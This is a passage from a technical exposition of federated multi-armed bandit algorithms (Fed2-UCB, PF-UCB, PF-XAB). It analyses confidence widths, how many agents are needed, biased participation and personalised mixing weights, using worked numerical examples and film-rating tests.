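There are $K-1$ inferior arms, so the probability that any of them overtakes is below $1/T$ once

$$M \ge \frac{8\sigma_c^2}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\log(KT).$$

A misleading sample can make every agent incur regret at every step, for a total proportional to $MT$. If this happens with probability $1/T$, it adds only on the order of $M$ to the expected regret.

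If the deviations are normal, the chance of a misleading sample falls exponentially with $M$ but no faster, so it takes on the order of $\log T$ agents to offset a loss proportional to $T$. As in the exact model, reports alone add at least $CM$ to the regret, so keeping regret to order $\log T$ allows at most order $\log T$ agents. Even if reports added no regret, every new agent would add some by trying the surviving arms, including the bad ones.

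The server therefore has to recruit a number of agents that grows in proportion to $\log T$, but it cannot calculate that number in advance because it does not know the gap. A gap of 0.01 requires a hundred times as many agents as a gap of 0.1. If the server recruits too few, it may settle permanently on the wrong arm, while recruiting too many leads to unnecessary reports and exploration.

### Fed2-UCB

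Shi and Shen's solution is to start with a few agents and admit more for as long as the leading arms remain too close to separate. Their algorithm, Fed2-UCB, works like Fed1-UCB, except that the server begins phase $p$ by admitting $g(p)$ new agents, which brings the group to $M(p) = g(1) + \dots + g(p)$. Old and new agents alike then pull each surviving arm $f(p)$ times, and their averages count equally. The width of the confidence interval now has two parts:

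$$B_p = \sqrt{6\sigma^2\eta_p\log T} + \sqrt{\frac{6\sigma_c^2\log T}{M(p)}}, \qquad \eta_p = \frac{1}{M(p)^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M(p)}\frac{1}{n_m}.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of times agent $m$ has pulled each surviving arm, which is $F(p)-F(q-1)$ if it joined in phase $q$. The part with $\sigma$ accounts for noise in the pulls, and $\eta_p$ combines the agents' unequal counts. The part with $\sigma_c$ accounts for the chance that the sampled agents differ from the population. It shrinks only when new agents join, so a server that stopped admitting agents might never separate two close arms.

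Shi and Shen recommend doubling the number of new agents in each phase, $g(p) = 2^p$, while keeping the number of pulls per phase constant, $f(p) = \kappa$. Doubling reduces the number of reports because every agent reports in every phase once it joins, and doubling builds the group in fewer phases. If the server added one agent per phase, building a group of $M$ agents would take about $M^2/2$ reports, which is of order $(\log T)^2$. With doubling, it takes about $2M$. For example, reaching 1,327 agents one at a time takes about 881,000 reports. Doubling takes 4,072 reports, although it overshoots to 2,046 agents in the tenth phase.

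With this schedule, the regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\frac{\kappa\log T}{\Delta_k} + \frac{C\log T}{\Delta_{\min}^2}.$$

To see where the bound comes from, note that about half the agents in any phase are new and have $\kappa$ pulls of each surviving arm, a quarter have $2\kappa$, an eighth have $3\kappa$, and so on. This makes $\eta_p$ about $0.69/(\kappa M(p))$. The server is sure to discard arm $k$ once $4B_p \le \Delta_k$, as in Fed1-UCB, and this condition becomes

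$$M(p) \ge \frac{96\log T}{\Delta_k^2}\left(\frac{0.83\,\sigma}{\sqrt\kappa}+\sigma_c\right)^2.$$

By then the group has pulled the arm about $2\kappa M(p)$ times, at a loss of $\Delta_k$ each time, which gives the sum in the regret bound. The last term comes from the reports the group sends before it can discard the arm closest to the best.

In the exact model, longer phases could keep the total communication loss constant as $T$ grew. Here the total must grow with $T$, because on the order of $\log T$ agents have to report at least once. Admitting agents gradually does reduce exploration, however. Ruling out an arm with a gap of 0.3 takes a ninth as many agents as ruling out one with a gap of 0.1, so small early groups can discard the worst arms, and most agents that join later never have to try them.

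### The size of the constants

Orders of growth hide how many agents the guarantee requires. If the spread equals the smallest gap and there are a million steps, then even with unlimited pulls the condition $4B_p \le \Delta_{\min}$ requires

$$M \ge 96\log(10^6) \approx 1{,}327.$$

In the four-arm example, agents' own means for an arm can differ by 0.6, so 0.3 is a suitable value of $\sigma_c$. With a gap of 0.1 between A and D, the condition requires about 12,000 agents. But by direct calculation, 235 agents are enough to bring the chance of a misleading sample below one in a million.

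Almost all of this difference comes from two safety margins. The intervals allow an error probability of order $1/T^3$ when $1/T$ would be enough, which triples the number of agents. The proof also requires the gap to be four times the width, which multiplies the number by 16. These margins make Fed2-UCB need more people or devices, whereas the same margins in Fed1-UCB only require more pulls. In practice, Fed2-UCB can stop earlier than the proof guarantees, as soon as the estimates are far enough apart.

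The width itself could also be smaller. Noise and sampling error are independent, so their variances add, and

$$\sqrt{6\log T\left(\sigma^2\eta_p + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{M(p)}\right)}$$

gives at least the same protection as the sum of the two square roots. When the two parts are equal, this width is 29% smaller, which halves the number of agents needed.

Comparing arms within each agent may give a larger saving. Suppose some users rate every film generously and others harshly, but they all rank the films the same way. Their mean ratings for any one film vary a lot, so $\sigma_c$ is large and Fed2-UCB requires many users. But the difference between two films is the same for everyone, so a single user's ratings could show which is better. The number of agents needed to rank the arms depends on how much these differences vary between agents, and the width in Fed2-UCB does not use this.

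Demirel and colleagues adapted the method to withstand false reports. Their version replaces the server's average with a median of group averages and recruits all its agents at the start.

### Simulated channels and real film ratings

In a simulation with a spread of 0.02, Shi and Shen ran Fed2-UCB with 10, 50 and 100 pulls of each surviving arm per phase. The table shows the worst case that the condition $4B_p \le \Delta_k$ allows for one arm with a gap of 0.02, with noise of 0.5, a penalty of 1 per report and a million steps.

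| Pulls per phase | Agents admitted | Loss from pulls | Loss from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 131,070 | 52,000 | 262,000 |
| 50 | 32,766 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| 100 | 16,382 | 65,000 | 33,000 |

With only ten pulls per phase, each agent's averages are so noisy that the server has to recruit many more agents, and the penalty for their reports is five times the penalty for exploration. Longer phases lower the total penalty here because the agents differ so little. The earlier formula gives 177 as the best number of pulls per agent, which is higher than any of the three settings. If the agents' preferences differed widely, shorter phases would compare more favourably.

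A simulation of this kind draws the agents' deviations from the same distribution that the algorithm assumes. Yuan and colleagues give a reason to be careful with artificial populations. When they split a set of handwritten digits among artificial clients, giving each a different mix of digits, the participation gap almost disappeared. The gap was clearly larger when each client held one real person's handwriting, even though the mix of digits varied less between clients.

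Shi and Shen's second test used real differences between people's film ratings, taken from the public MovieLens collection. The agents were 2,113 users, and the arms were 100 groups of films. The smallest gap was only about 0.0053. Using a fixed sample of 200 users failed to find the best group. Using all 2,113 users from the start avoided that mistake but took too many pulls, since having every user pull every arm just once already takes 211,300. Fed2-UCB avoided both problems by admitting users gradually.

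A sample of 200 users could give the wrong answer. If the difference between a user's own means for the two best groups has a standard deviation of 0.075 across users, the average difference in a random sample of 200 has a standard deviation of about 0.005, almost as large as the gap. The sample would reverse the order of the two groups about 15% of the time, even if the server knew every sampled user's tastes perfectly, and other close groups would make an error more likely.

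However, the guarantee cannot explain Fed2-UCB's success, because the proof requires far more users than the test had. If users' own means for a group have a spread of 0.05, it requires about 118,000 users over a million steps, 56 times as many as in the test. The test also differs from the approximate model because its population is finite. When $M$ of $N$ agents take part, sampling without replacement multiplies the variance from sampling agents by $(N-M)/(N-1)$. This factor is close to 1 for a small sample and zero when everyone takes part, which is the exact model. Fed2-UCB's confidence width omits this factor, so it is wider than necessary once the sample includes much of the population.

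### Unknown spread, related agents and departures

Fed2-UCB needs to know $\sigma_c$ before it starts. If the value is too low, the server may discard the common best arm because of an unrepresentative early sample. If it is twice the true value, the sampling part of the condition requires four times as many agents. For rewards between 0 and 1, a value of 0.5 is always safe, but with a gap of 0.1 it requires about 33,000 agents, compared with 1,327 if the true spread is 0.1.

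The server could estimate the spread from the reports. If every agent has pulled an arm $n$ times, the variance between their averages should be about $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma^2/n$, so subtracting $\sigma^2/n$ gives an estimate of $\sigma_c^2$. This works poorly when a small minority is very different from everyone else. If the minority is 1% of the population, a random sample of a hundred agents has a 37% chance of missing it, and the server would then underestimate how much agents differ.

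The agents also have to be independent draws. Phones in the same building hear much the same interference, and patients at one clinic may respond alike. Survey statisticians allow for this with a design effect. If agents come in clusters of $b$ and their deviations have a correlation of $\rho$ within a cluster, the variance from sampling agents is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{M}\bigl(1+(b-1)\rho\bigr).$$

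With clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the required number of agents is 10.5 times as large as with independent agents, or about 14,000 instead of 1,327. *Extreme Population Selection under Multistage Sampling design With Applications* (Shivam, Chattopadhyay and Hazra, 2026) builds clustering into a bandit-style method for choosing the best of several populations, which correspond to arms. The error of each estimate shrinks as more clusters are sampled, while sampling more people from the same clusters would reduce it much less.

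Fed2-UCB assumes that agents never leave, but random departures do less harm here than in the exact model. The target stays the same, and a new agent drawn at random from the population can replace the one that left. The server can also keep the departed agent's results, which are still evidence about the population. The sample becomes biased, however, if an agent's chance of joining or staying depends on its preferences.

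### When participation is biased

Suppose the three types are still equally common, but agents of type 1 are three times as likely to join as the others. They then make up 60% of recruits instead of a third, and A averages 0.66 among recruits, above D's 0.6. With nine recruits, the chance of a misleading sample rises from 0.15 to 0.73. A fair sample of a hundred recruits would almost never be misleading, but here the chance of choosing the wrong arm rises to 0.97. The confidence interval still narrows around 0.66 as more agents join, because its width accounts for random sampling error but not for bias.

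This kind of bias is likely in practice. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* that phones usually take part in federated training only while they are charging, idle and on an unmetered connection, so participation depends on their owners' habits. According to *FedeRage* (2026), a paper on training with irregular participation, clients that are rarely available often hold rare or distinctive data.

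Yuan and colleagues chose at random which clients to leave out of training, so the participants were a fair sample of all the clients, and the participation gaps they measured do not include this effect. The gap could be larger for people whom the system cannot reach than for clients left out at random.

Even if every agent joins at some point, those that take part more often can have too much influence, as happens when agents drop out of a fixed group. Fed2-UCB largely avoids this problem because it admits each agent once and then weights all agents equally. If agents who are often available join sooner, their share of the group falls as others arrive. But the server permanently discards arms as it goes, so an arm that is popular with agents who join late may be gone before they arrive.

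Sun and colleagues study a rule, already used in some deployed systems, that makes clients wait a minimum number of rounds before taking part again. They show that longer waits make participation more even, and that at the longest possible wait clients take turns. They also propose a method that estimates how often each client takes part and corrects for it. Both approaches adjust how much weight each known client has. When the agents in a bandit are a sample from a larger population, the server also has to correct for agents who are less likely to join at all.

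Survey researchers do this by weighting each person by one over their probability of being sampled. Shivam and colleagues use the same weighting. In the example, type 1 agents would get a third of the weight of the others, which brings A's expected average back to 0.5. With these weights, an estimate from 100 agents is only about as precise as one from 77 equally weighted agents. The server also needs to know each agent's probability of joining. A survey designer chooses these probabilities, but a server that relies on volunteers has to estimate them and may not know the agents' types.

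The right weights depend on whom the choice is for. Yuan and colleagues allow the target to weight clients equally or in proportion to their data. Suppose agents of type 1 joined more often because they used the service three times as much. If the aim was to do well on the average use, A would be the right choice and the sample would need no correction. The sample would lead the server to the wrong option only if the aim was to do well for the average person.

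No weighting can correct for people who never join. Sun and colleagues assume that every client has some chance of taking part, and Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability*, assume that every client is available often enough over any sufficiently long period. Suppose instead that a share $u$ of the population never joins, and that one arm leads another by $\Delta'$ among everyone else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the missing people could prefer the other arm by as much as 1. The leading arm is certain to be better for the whole population only if

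$$(1-u)\Delta' > u, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad u < \frac{\Delta'}{1+\Delta'}.$$

For a lead of 0.1, this allows up to 9% of the population to be missing, and for a lead of 0.0053, only about 0.5%. These limits assume that the missing people's preferences are as unfavorable to the leading option as possible, and evidence that they are less extreme would relax the limits. That evidence has to come from outside the participants' feedback, for example from lending test phones to people whose own devices cannot take part.

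## Mixing the common objective with each agent's own

An agent that plays the common best arm may do poorly by its own feedback. In the four-arm example, agent 1 gets 0.6 from arm D but would get 0.9 from arm A. Shi and colleagues allow a compromise by scoring each pull partly on the agent's own mean and partly on the common mean. The mixed mean of arm $k$ for agent $m$ is

$$\mu'_{k,m} = \alpha\,\mu_{k,m} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

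where $\alpha$ is the mixing weight. At $\alpha=0$ only the common mean counts, as in Fed1-UCB. At $\alpha=1$ the agents are $M$ separate learners. Regret now compares each agent with its own best mixed arm. Write $\Delta'_{k,m}$ for the amount by which the mixed mean of arm $k$ falls short of that arm's for agent $m$, and $N_{k,m}(T)$ for the number of times the agent pulls arm $k$. With the same charge for messages as before, the group's regret is

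$$R(T) = \sum_{m,k}\Delta'_{k,m}\,\mathbb{E}[N_{k,m}(T)] + C\,M\,T_c.$$

An agent's own mean enters the mixture twice, because it is also part of the common average. Written out in full, the mixed mean is

$$\mu'_{k,m} = \left(\alpha+\frac{1-\alpha}{M}\right)\mu_{k,m} + \frac{1-\alpha}{M}\sum_{n\ne m}\mu_{k,n}.$$

With three agents and $\alpha=0.2$, an agent's own mean has a weight of 0.47 and each of the other two has 0.27.

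The best arm can now differ from agent to agent, yet each agent still needs the others' data to find its own. The exception is an agent with a strong preference and a high $\alpha$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent's own means for two arms differ by $d$, the other agents cannot reverse the order once

$$d > \frac{(1-\alpha)(M-1)}{1-\alpha+M\alpha}.$$

In the example, agent 1 could therefore be sure without any messages that A is its best arm if $\alpha$ were above 0.65. Agent 3 prefers C to D by only 0.1, so it would need $\alpha$ above 0.86.

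### When agents leave the common best arm

Arm D has a mixed mean of 0.6 for every agent, whatever $\alpha$ is. For agent 1, the mixed mean of A is $0.5+0.4\alpha$, which overtakes D at $\alpha=0.25$. Agent 2's favourite, B, has a mixed mean of $0.4+0.4\alpha$ and overtakes D at $\alpha=0.5$. For agent 3, C has a mixed mean of $0.3+0.4\alpha$ and overtakes D at $\alpha=0.75$.

| Mixing weight | Arms of agents 1, 2, 3 | Total own reward | Total common reward |
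|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | D, D, D | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | A, D, D | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | A, B, D | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Above 0.75 | A, B, C | 2.4 | 1.2 |

In general, suppose an agent would gain $g$ in own reward by leaving the common best arm for another, at a loss of $l$ in common reward. It should leave once $\alpha g > (1-\alpha)l$, that is, once

$$\alpha > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

Agent 1 gains 0.3 at a loss of 0.1, while agent 3 gains 0.1 at a loss of 0.3. Raising $\alpha$ therefore first allows the departures with the smallest loss relative to the gain, which treats the agents unequally. At $\alpha=0.3$, agent 1 plays its favourite arm while the other two stay with D, only because agent 1's favourite is less bad for the others.

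Changing $\alpha$ also changes how hard the problem is. The gap between A and D for agent 1 is $|0.1-0.4\alpha|$, which is 0.1 at $\alpha=0$, 0.02 at $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.004 at $\alpha=0.24$. The number of pulls needed to rank the two arms grows as one over the square of the gap, so it is 25 times as large at 0.2 as at 0, and 625 times as large at 0.24. Near the switching point, agent 1 loses little by choosing the wrong one of these arms, because they are almost equally good for it. But the other agents have to supply much of the data, which includes pulling A, a poor arm for them.

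### The PF-UCB algorithm

Shi and colleagues' algorithm, PF-UCB, uses phased elimination, but each agent keeps its own list of arms that could still be its best. A shared list contains every arm that is on at least one agent's list. All the lists start with all $K$ arms, and phase $p$ runs as follows:

1. Each agent pulls every arm on the shared list $\lceil(1-\alpha)f(p)\rceil$ times.
2. It pulls every arm on its own list another $\lceil M\alpha f(p)\rceil$ times.
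3. It sends the server its average for every arm on the shared list. While it waits for slower agents, it plays the arm that looked best for it after the previous phase.
4. The server averages the reports and sends the results to everyone. Each agent mixes them with its own averages, using the weight $\alpha$, and drops any arm that trails its leader by at least $2B_p$.
5. Each agent sends in its shortened list, and the server returns the new shared list.

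An agent with only one arm left has found its best arm and stops exploring for itself. It still has to explore for the other agents until the shared list is empty.

Agents with longer lists take longer to finish step 2, so the others may have to wait. Waiting adds little regret because a waiting agent plays the arm that looks best so far, which is increasingly likely to be its best arm as data accumulate.

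The confidence width, for noise of size $\sigma$, is

$$B_p = \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2\log T}{M\,F(p)}},$$

where $F(p)=f(1)+\dots+f(p)$, as before. It does not depend on $\alpha$, because the two exploration lengths match the weights in the mixed mean. Suppose there are three agents, $\alpha=0.2$ and $f(p)=100$. An agent pulls an arm on its own list 80 times for the group and another 60 times for itself, and it can count on 80 pulls from each of the others. The proportions 140 to 80 to 80 are the same as those of the weights, 0.47 to 0.27 to 0.27.

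For a given total number of pulls, this division makes a weighted average as precise as possible. Leaving out rounding, the variance of the agent's mixed estimate is at most

$$\left(\frac{1-\alpha+M\alpha}{M}\right)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha+M\alpha)F(p)} + (M-1)\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{M}\right)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)F(p)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{M\,F(p)}.$$

This is the variance of a plain average of $MF(p)$ pulls. In practice the variance is often lower, because the reports also include the extra pulls that other agents make for themselves. If the arm in the example is still on all three lists, each agent has pulled it 140 times, and the variance is 23% lower than the formula gives.

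The same pull may cause a much larger loss for one agent than for another, and the basic algorithm ignores this. To minimise the total loss for a given precision, each agent would pull an arm in proportion to the agent's weight divided by the square root of the arm's gap for that agent. Shi and colleagues tested a version that estimates the gaps as it runs. It had lower regret at $\alpha=0.5$ in a simulation with four agents and nine arms, but they have no proof that it is better in general. Agents would also have to share their estimated gaps, which could reveal more about their preferences.

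### One undecided agent can cost the others a lot

With phases of length $f(p)=2^p\log T$, Shi and colleagues prove that the regret of PF-UCB is at most of order

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{k\ne k'_{*,m}}\left[\frac{\alpha}{\Delta'_{k,m}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{M}\cdot\frac{\Delta'_{k,m}}{(\Delta'_k)^2}\right]\log T.$$

Here $k'_{*,m}$ is agent $m$'s best mixed arm, and $\Delta'_k$ is the smallest mixed gap of arm $k$ among the agents for which it is not the best. The first term is agent $m$'s loss from exploring for itself, which depends only on its own gaps. The second is its loss from exploring for others. Agent $m$ loses $\Delta'_{k,m}$ with every pull of arm $k$, but the number of pulls depends on the agent for which the arm is hardest to rule out.

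At $\alpha=1$ the second term disappears, leaving the regret of $M$ separate learners. At $\alpha=0$ the bound has the same order as Fed1-UCB's. For $\alpha$ between these values, the second term can be very large.

Take the four-arm example with $\alpha=0.2$, a million steps and noise of 0.5. D is still best for all three agents, but for agent 1 its lead over A is only 0.02. The proof guarantees that agent 1 can drop A once

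$$M\,F(p) \ge \frac{64\,\sigma^2\log T}{0.02^2} \approx 553{,}000.$$

Without rounding up to whole phases, agents 2 and 3 may each have to pull A 147,000 times by then. A is 0.14 worse than D for them, so together they lose about 41,000. Agent 1 loses about 5,000 from its pulls of A, bringing the total to about 46,000. If agent 1 had played A for all one million steps, it would have lost only 20,000 and the others would have lost nothing.

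Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.2 does not change any agent's best arm, but the guaranteed limit on the loss from A rises from about 2,200 to 46,000. A practical version could let an agent settle for an arm close enough to its best. Finding the exact best arm is worthwhile only if the agents will use it for long enough.

The printed bound also omits a case. At $\alpha=0.3$, A is the best arm for agent 1, again by 0.02, while agents 2 and 3 can quickly rule it out because it is 0.16 worse than D for them. Agent 1 keeps A on its list until it has ruled out D, and it needs the others' results for both arms, so agents 2 and 3 must keep pulling A after they have ruled it out. The bound does not count these extra pulls, and the two agents have to pull A up to 64 times as often as it allows. Including agent 1's lead over its second-best arm when calculating $\Delta'_k$ fixes this. *Near-Optimal Collaborative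 Learning in Bandits* uses this convention for its gaps.

Communication adds little regret by comparison. Each phase has two exchanges, and if phases double in length, the number of phases needed is only about $\log_2(1/(M\Delta'^2_{\min}))$ plus a constant, where $\Delta'_{\min}$ is the smallest mixed gap. At $\alpha=0.2$, the three agents need at most 13 phases, however large $T$ is. If each exchange adds 1 to the regret per agent, communication adds at most 78 in total.

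### Tests on simulated agents and film ratings

Shi and colleagues first tested PF-UCB on a simulated problem with four agents and nine arms. Each agent has a favourite arm that gives it a reward of 1 and the others 0. It also has a compromise arm that gives it 0.9 and the others between 0.3 and 0.4. The ninth arm gives everyone 0.5 and is the common best, though only by 0.0125. As $\alpha$ rises, three agents should switch from the ninth arm to their compromise arms at $\alpha = 0.03$, and the fourth at $\alpha = 0.09$. All four should then switch to their favourites at around $\alpha = 0.7$.

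PF-UCB settled on the right arms at every value of $\alpha$ tested. Over a million steps, the agents sent 104 messages at $\alpha=0$ and between 56 and 80 at 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. If each agent sent two messages per phase, these counts correspond to 13 phases at $\alpha=0$ and 7 to 10 at the other values. This difference is roughly what we would expect from the smallest gap between arms, which is 0.0125 at $\alpha=0$ and between 0.05 and 0.1 at the other values. Separating the closest arms at $\alpha=0$ therefore takes 16 to 64 times as many pulls, or four to six more doublings.

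The second test used the MovieLens film ratings again, this time with 2,113 users split at random into ten groups (the agents) and 10,197 films split at random into 40 groups (the arms). Some mixed gaps were only about 0.0001, and at $\alpha=0.1$ the algorithm had not ruled out every inferior arm by the end of the run. Choosing the wrong one of two arms this close matters little, since an agent would lose only about 100 in reward over a million steps.

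Shi and colleagues also plotted the rewards against $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$, the agents' choices earned nearly the highest possible common reward, but their own rewards were well below the maximum. As $\alpha$ rose, their own rewards increased and the common reward fell. At $\alpha=1$, their own rewards were nearly the highest possible.

The direction of this trade-off follows from the definition of the mixed mean. If a higher $\alpha$ led to less own reward, the agents' new choices would have to bring more common reward to make up for it. But then those choices would already have been better at the lower $\alpha$, where common reward counts for more. The curve is therefore a check that the algorithm finds the right arms, but it does not show which $\alpha$ is best. It is also a limited test of disagreement, because each agent represents about 211 randomly chosen users and many of the differences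 between agents are probably due to chance.

### A continuous range of options

Some choices do not come as a list of arms. Arabzadeh, Grant and Leslie (2024), in *Federated X-armed Bandit with Flexible Personalisation*, give the example of hospitals looking for the best dose of a new drug, which could be any amount within a range. The effect of dose $x$ on the patients of hospital $m$ is now a function $\mu_m(x)$. The average of these functions is $\mu(x)$, and each hospital wants the dose with the highest value of

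$$\mu'_m(x) = \alpha\,\mu_m(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\mu(x).$$

The PF-XAB algorithm applies the two kinds of exploration in PF-UCB to regions of the range. All agents repeatedly halve the range according to the same plan. In each phase, an agent tests the midpoint of every region on the shared list and runs extra tests for the regions on its own list. It drops the regions that look clearly worse, splits the rest in half and starts the next phase. At a depth chosen in advance, it stops exploring and plays the best point it has found.

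A region may contain a much better point than its midpoint. The algorithm therefore assumes that, after $h$ divisions, the midpoint of the region with the best point is at most $\nu\rho^h$ below that point, for known numbers $\nu$ and $\rho<1$. An agent drops a region $i$ if

$$\bar\mu'_i + \nu\rho^h \le \bar\mu'_{\text{lead}} - 2B_p,$$

where $\bar\mu'_i$ is its mixed average for the region and $\bar\mu'_{\text{lead}}$ is the highest of these averages. (The printed algorithm picks the leader by own averages, but the proof needs mixed ones.) Setting

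$$f(p) = \frac{2\log T}{M\nu^2\rho^{2h}}$$

makes $B_p$ equal to $\nu\rho^h$, so the agents never spend pulls on reducing noise far below the error from using midpoints. If the operator sets $\rho$ too low, the agents may discard the best region for good. Setting it too high makes them explore for longer than necessary.

The proof requires the mixed functions to be smooth near their peaks, but Arabzadeh and colleagues assume this only for the agents' own functions. An agent's own function can be smooth near its peak and still drop sharply elsewhere, perhaps where the mixed function is highest. The proof works if every agent's own function changes gradually over the whole range.

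With that assumption, the regret is at most of order

$$T^{(d+2)/(d+3)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed number of agents. The number $d$ describes how many near-best regions there are. To cover all the points within about $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ regions of size $\varepsilon$. For functions with a few clear peaks, $d$ is often 0, and the bound is then of order $T^{2/3}$.

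The rate is this high because each agent also explores for the others. Suppose the agents stop when the regions have size $\varepsilon$. Telling regions apart at that scale takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls each, and an agent has about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ regions on its own list. These are all nearly the best for it, so each pull loses only about $\varepsilon$, and the total loss is $\varepsilon^{-(d+1)}$. The regions on other agents' lists need as many pulls, but a region that is good for one agent may be terrible for another, so a pull can lose as much as 1. The total is then $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$. Playing the final choice loses up to $\varepsilon T$. The last two losses balance at $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(d+3)}$, which gives the bound. An agent that explored only for itself could achieve $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$. For a million steps and $d=0$, the rate is 10,000 when agents explore for each other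 and 1,000 when an agent explores only for itself.

The bound has the same order for every $\alpha$, and Arabzadeh and colleagues suspect this is because it is not tight. The problem is indeed easier at both extremes. At $\alpha=1$ no agent explores for others, and at $\alpha=0$ all agents want the same regions, so exploring for others adds no more regret than exploring for oneself. For values in between, Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Collaborative Learning in Kernel-based Bandits for Distributed Users*, proved that a regret rate of about $T^{2/3}$ is unavoidable for a related class of smooth functions.

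Salgia and colleagues also tested whether agents can do well by sharing data without exploring for one another's benefit. In their model, each agent has its own mixing weight. Their algorithm reserves some steps for exploration, in which every agent tests the point where its estimate of its own function is most uncertain. They compared it with standard algorithms that used every agent's results at every step but had each agent choose tests to suit its own mixed objective. With 50 agents and 2,000 steps, their algorithm had lower regret despite receiving less data. If an agent tests only near its own best point, its data provide little information about its function near the other agents' best points, even if it shares all its data.

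Arabzadeh and colleagues tested PF-XAB with ten agents on two artificial functions with many peaks, for values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. They also used it to tune a program that detects landmines in radar data, where each agent had data from different minefields. In the landmine test, at $\alpha=0.4$, PF-XAB had lower regret than two earlier algorithms, the one in *Federated X-Armed Bandit* (2022), which searches for the common best point, and the one in *Personalized Federated X-armed Bandit* (2023), which searches for each agent's own. As Arabzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is not quite fair, since they scored all three on the mixed objective and only PF-XAB is designed for it. The result shows that the change of objective matters in practice, but it is little evidence of which algorithm explores more efficiently.

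### Who should set the mixing weight

Feedback cannot determine the right $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ is part of the goal. Tuning it to maximize an agent's own reward would lead to 1 in the long run, and tuning it to maximize the common reward would lead to 0. Arabzadeh and colleagues leave the choice to "the practitioner".

In ordinary federated learning, by contrast, a similar weight often serves only to improve each participant's predictions, so an algorithm can fit it to data. *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning* (2020) mixes a shared model with a local one in this way. The best weight on the local model is small if a device's data resemble everyone else's and close to 1 if they are very different. *RegionFed* (2026), a system for interpreting shoppers' searches, calculates the weight from the distance between a region's model and the shared one. Using these rules in a bandit with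 a mixed objective would change the objective whenever the estimates changed.

Sometimes $\alpha$ corresponds to a measurable quantity. Suppose 70% of the people affected by a clinic's choice are its regular patients, and the other 30% are a cross-section of the patients of all the clinics in the group. The average benefit of a treatment then equals its mixed mean with $\alpha=0.7$. The same would hold for a local recommender system that serves both regular customers and visitors from elsewhere.

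Mixing the two objectives makes sense only if the same choice has to serve both. In the radio example, each phone may need the best channel for its own transmissions, while the base station needs one for the whole cell. If these are separate decisions, each phone can use its own best channel while the station uses the common best, and FEDELIM finds both.

A low $\alpha$ also differs from caring about other agents' rewards. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019) studies two players, Alice and Bob, who face the same arms. Alice's utility is her own total reward plus $\lambda$ times Bob's, where $\lambda$ runs from $-1$ for rivals to 1 for full cooperation. Brânzei and Peres prove that cooperating players are willing to explore more than a single player would, and that competing players explore less. Alice's utility counts the reward Bob actually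 gets from the arm he chooses, whereas agent 1's score in the mixed objective depends on how well agent 1's arm would do for the others if they pulled it too. If the three agents in the four-arm example keep their own rewards, playing D for the others' sake would help nobody, however much they care about one another.

If the choices do affect everyone, letting each agent set its own $\alpha$ can harm the group. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) analyses participants who estimate a shared quantity together. They all want a precise estimate, but when their true values differ, each also wants extra weight on its own samples, to pull the result towards its own mean. An agent in a mixed bandit has the same reason to ask for a higher $\alpha$, whatever the effect on the group. An operator responsible for the shared benefit is therefore better placed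 to set $\alpha$, although agents may reasonably want a say in it.

A single mixing weight for all agents may be good enough. *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?* (2026) compares ways of deciding how much of a shared model each client should adapt to its own data, judging them on both performance and deployment cost. The best single setting for all clients lost 6.5% on average compared with the best setting for each client, while adapting the whole model for everyone lost 409%. This is only suggestive for bandits, because the study varied how much of the model to personalise and kept the objective fixed.

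An operator who is unsure which $\alpha$ to use could first run a trial in which every agent pulls every arm equally often. Each agent can then use its own averages and the common ones to calculate its best arm for any $\alpha$, and the server can make a table like the one for the four-arm example. The operator can choose $\alpha$ by comparing outcomes, such as 0.3 more for agent 1 against 0.1 less for the group. Starting PF-UCB with a fixed $\alpha$ would not allow this comparison, because the algorithm soon discards arms that might be best at another value.

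### A common part that depends on who takes part

The common part of the mixed mean is the average over the participating agents, so a change in the group changes everyone's objective. Adding two more agents like agent 1 raises A's common mean to 0.66 and lowers B's from 0.4 to 0.32. At $\alpha=0.1$, agent 2's best arm then changes from D to A, although A is no better for agent 2 than before. At $\alpha=0.55$, it changes from B to D. A weight that the group agreed on as a fair compromise may therefore stop being fair after other agents join.

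Shi and colleagues designed PF-UCB for a fixed group of reliable agents, such as a few institutions. They suggest that a server could sample from whichever agents are available, but they have no regret guarantee for that case. Xu proves that when agents differ, regret in an open group, which new agents can join, depends linearly on the errors in the initial estimates of the new agents' means, and that this dependence is unavoidable.

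If the participants are a sample and the goal is to mix an agent's own mean with the population mean, the confidence width needs an extra part for sampling error, as in Fed2-UCB. Only the common part of the mixture is exposed to this error. With a between-agent spread of $\sigma_c$, the standard deviation from sampling agents is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt M}.$$

For the same mixed gap, the number of agents required is therefore proportional to $(1-\alpha)^2$. Giving half the weight to the agent's own mean reduces this number to about a quarter of what is required when all the weight is on the population mean. If the sample is biased, the resulting error in the common part is also multiplied by $1-\alpha$.

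## The least exploration that mixed objectives require

In the four-arm example with a mixing weight of 0.2, PF-UCB's guarantee allows a loss of about 46,000 before agent 1 rules out arm A. Only a lower bound that holds for every algorithm can show how much of this loss is unavoidable. *Near-Optimal Collaborative Learning in Bandits*, by Clémence Réda, Sattar Vakili and Emilie Kaufmann, proves such a bound for a broader class of objectives.

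### A weight for every pair of agents

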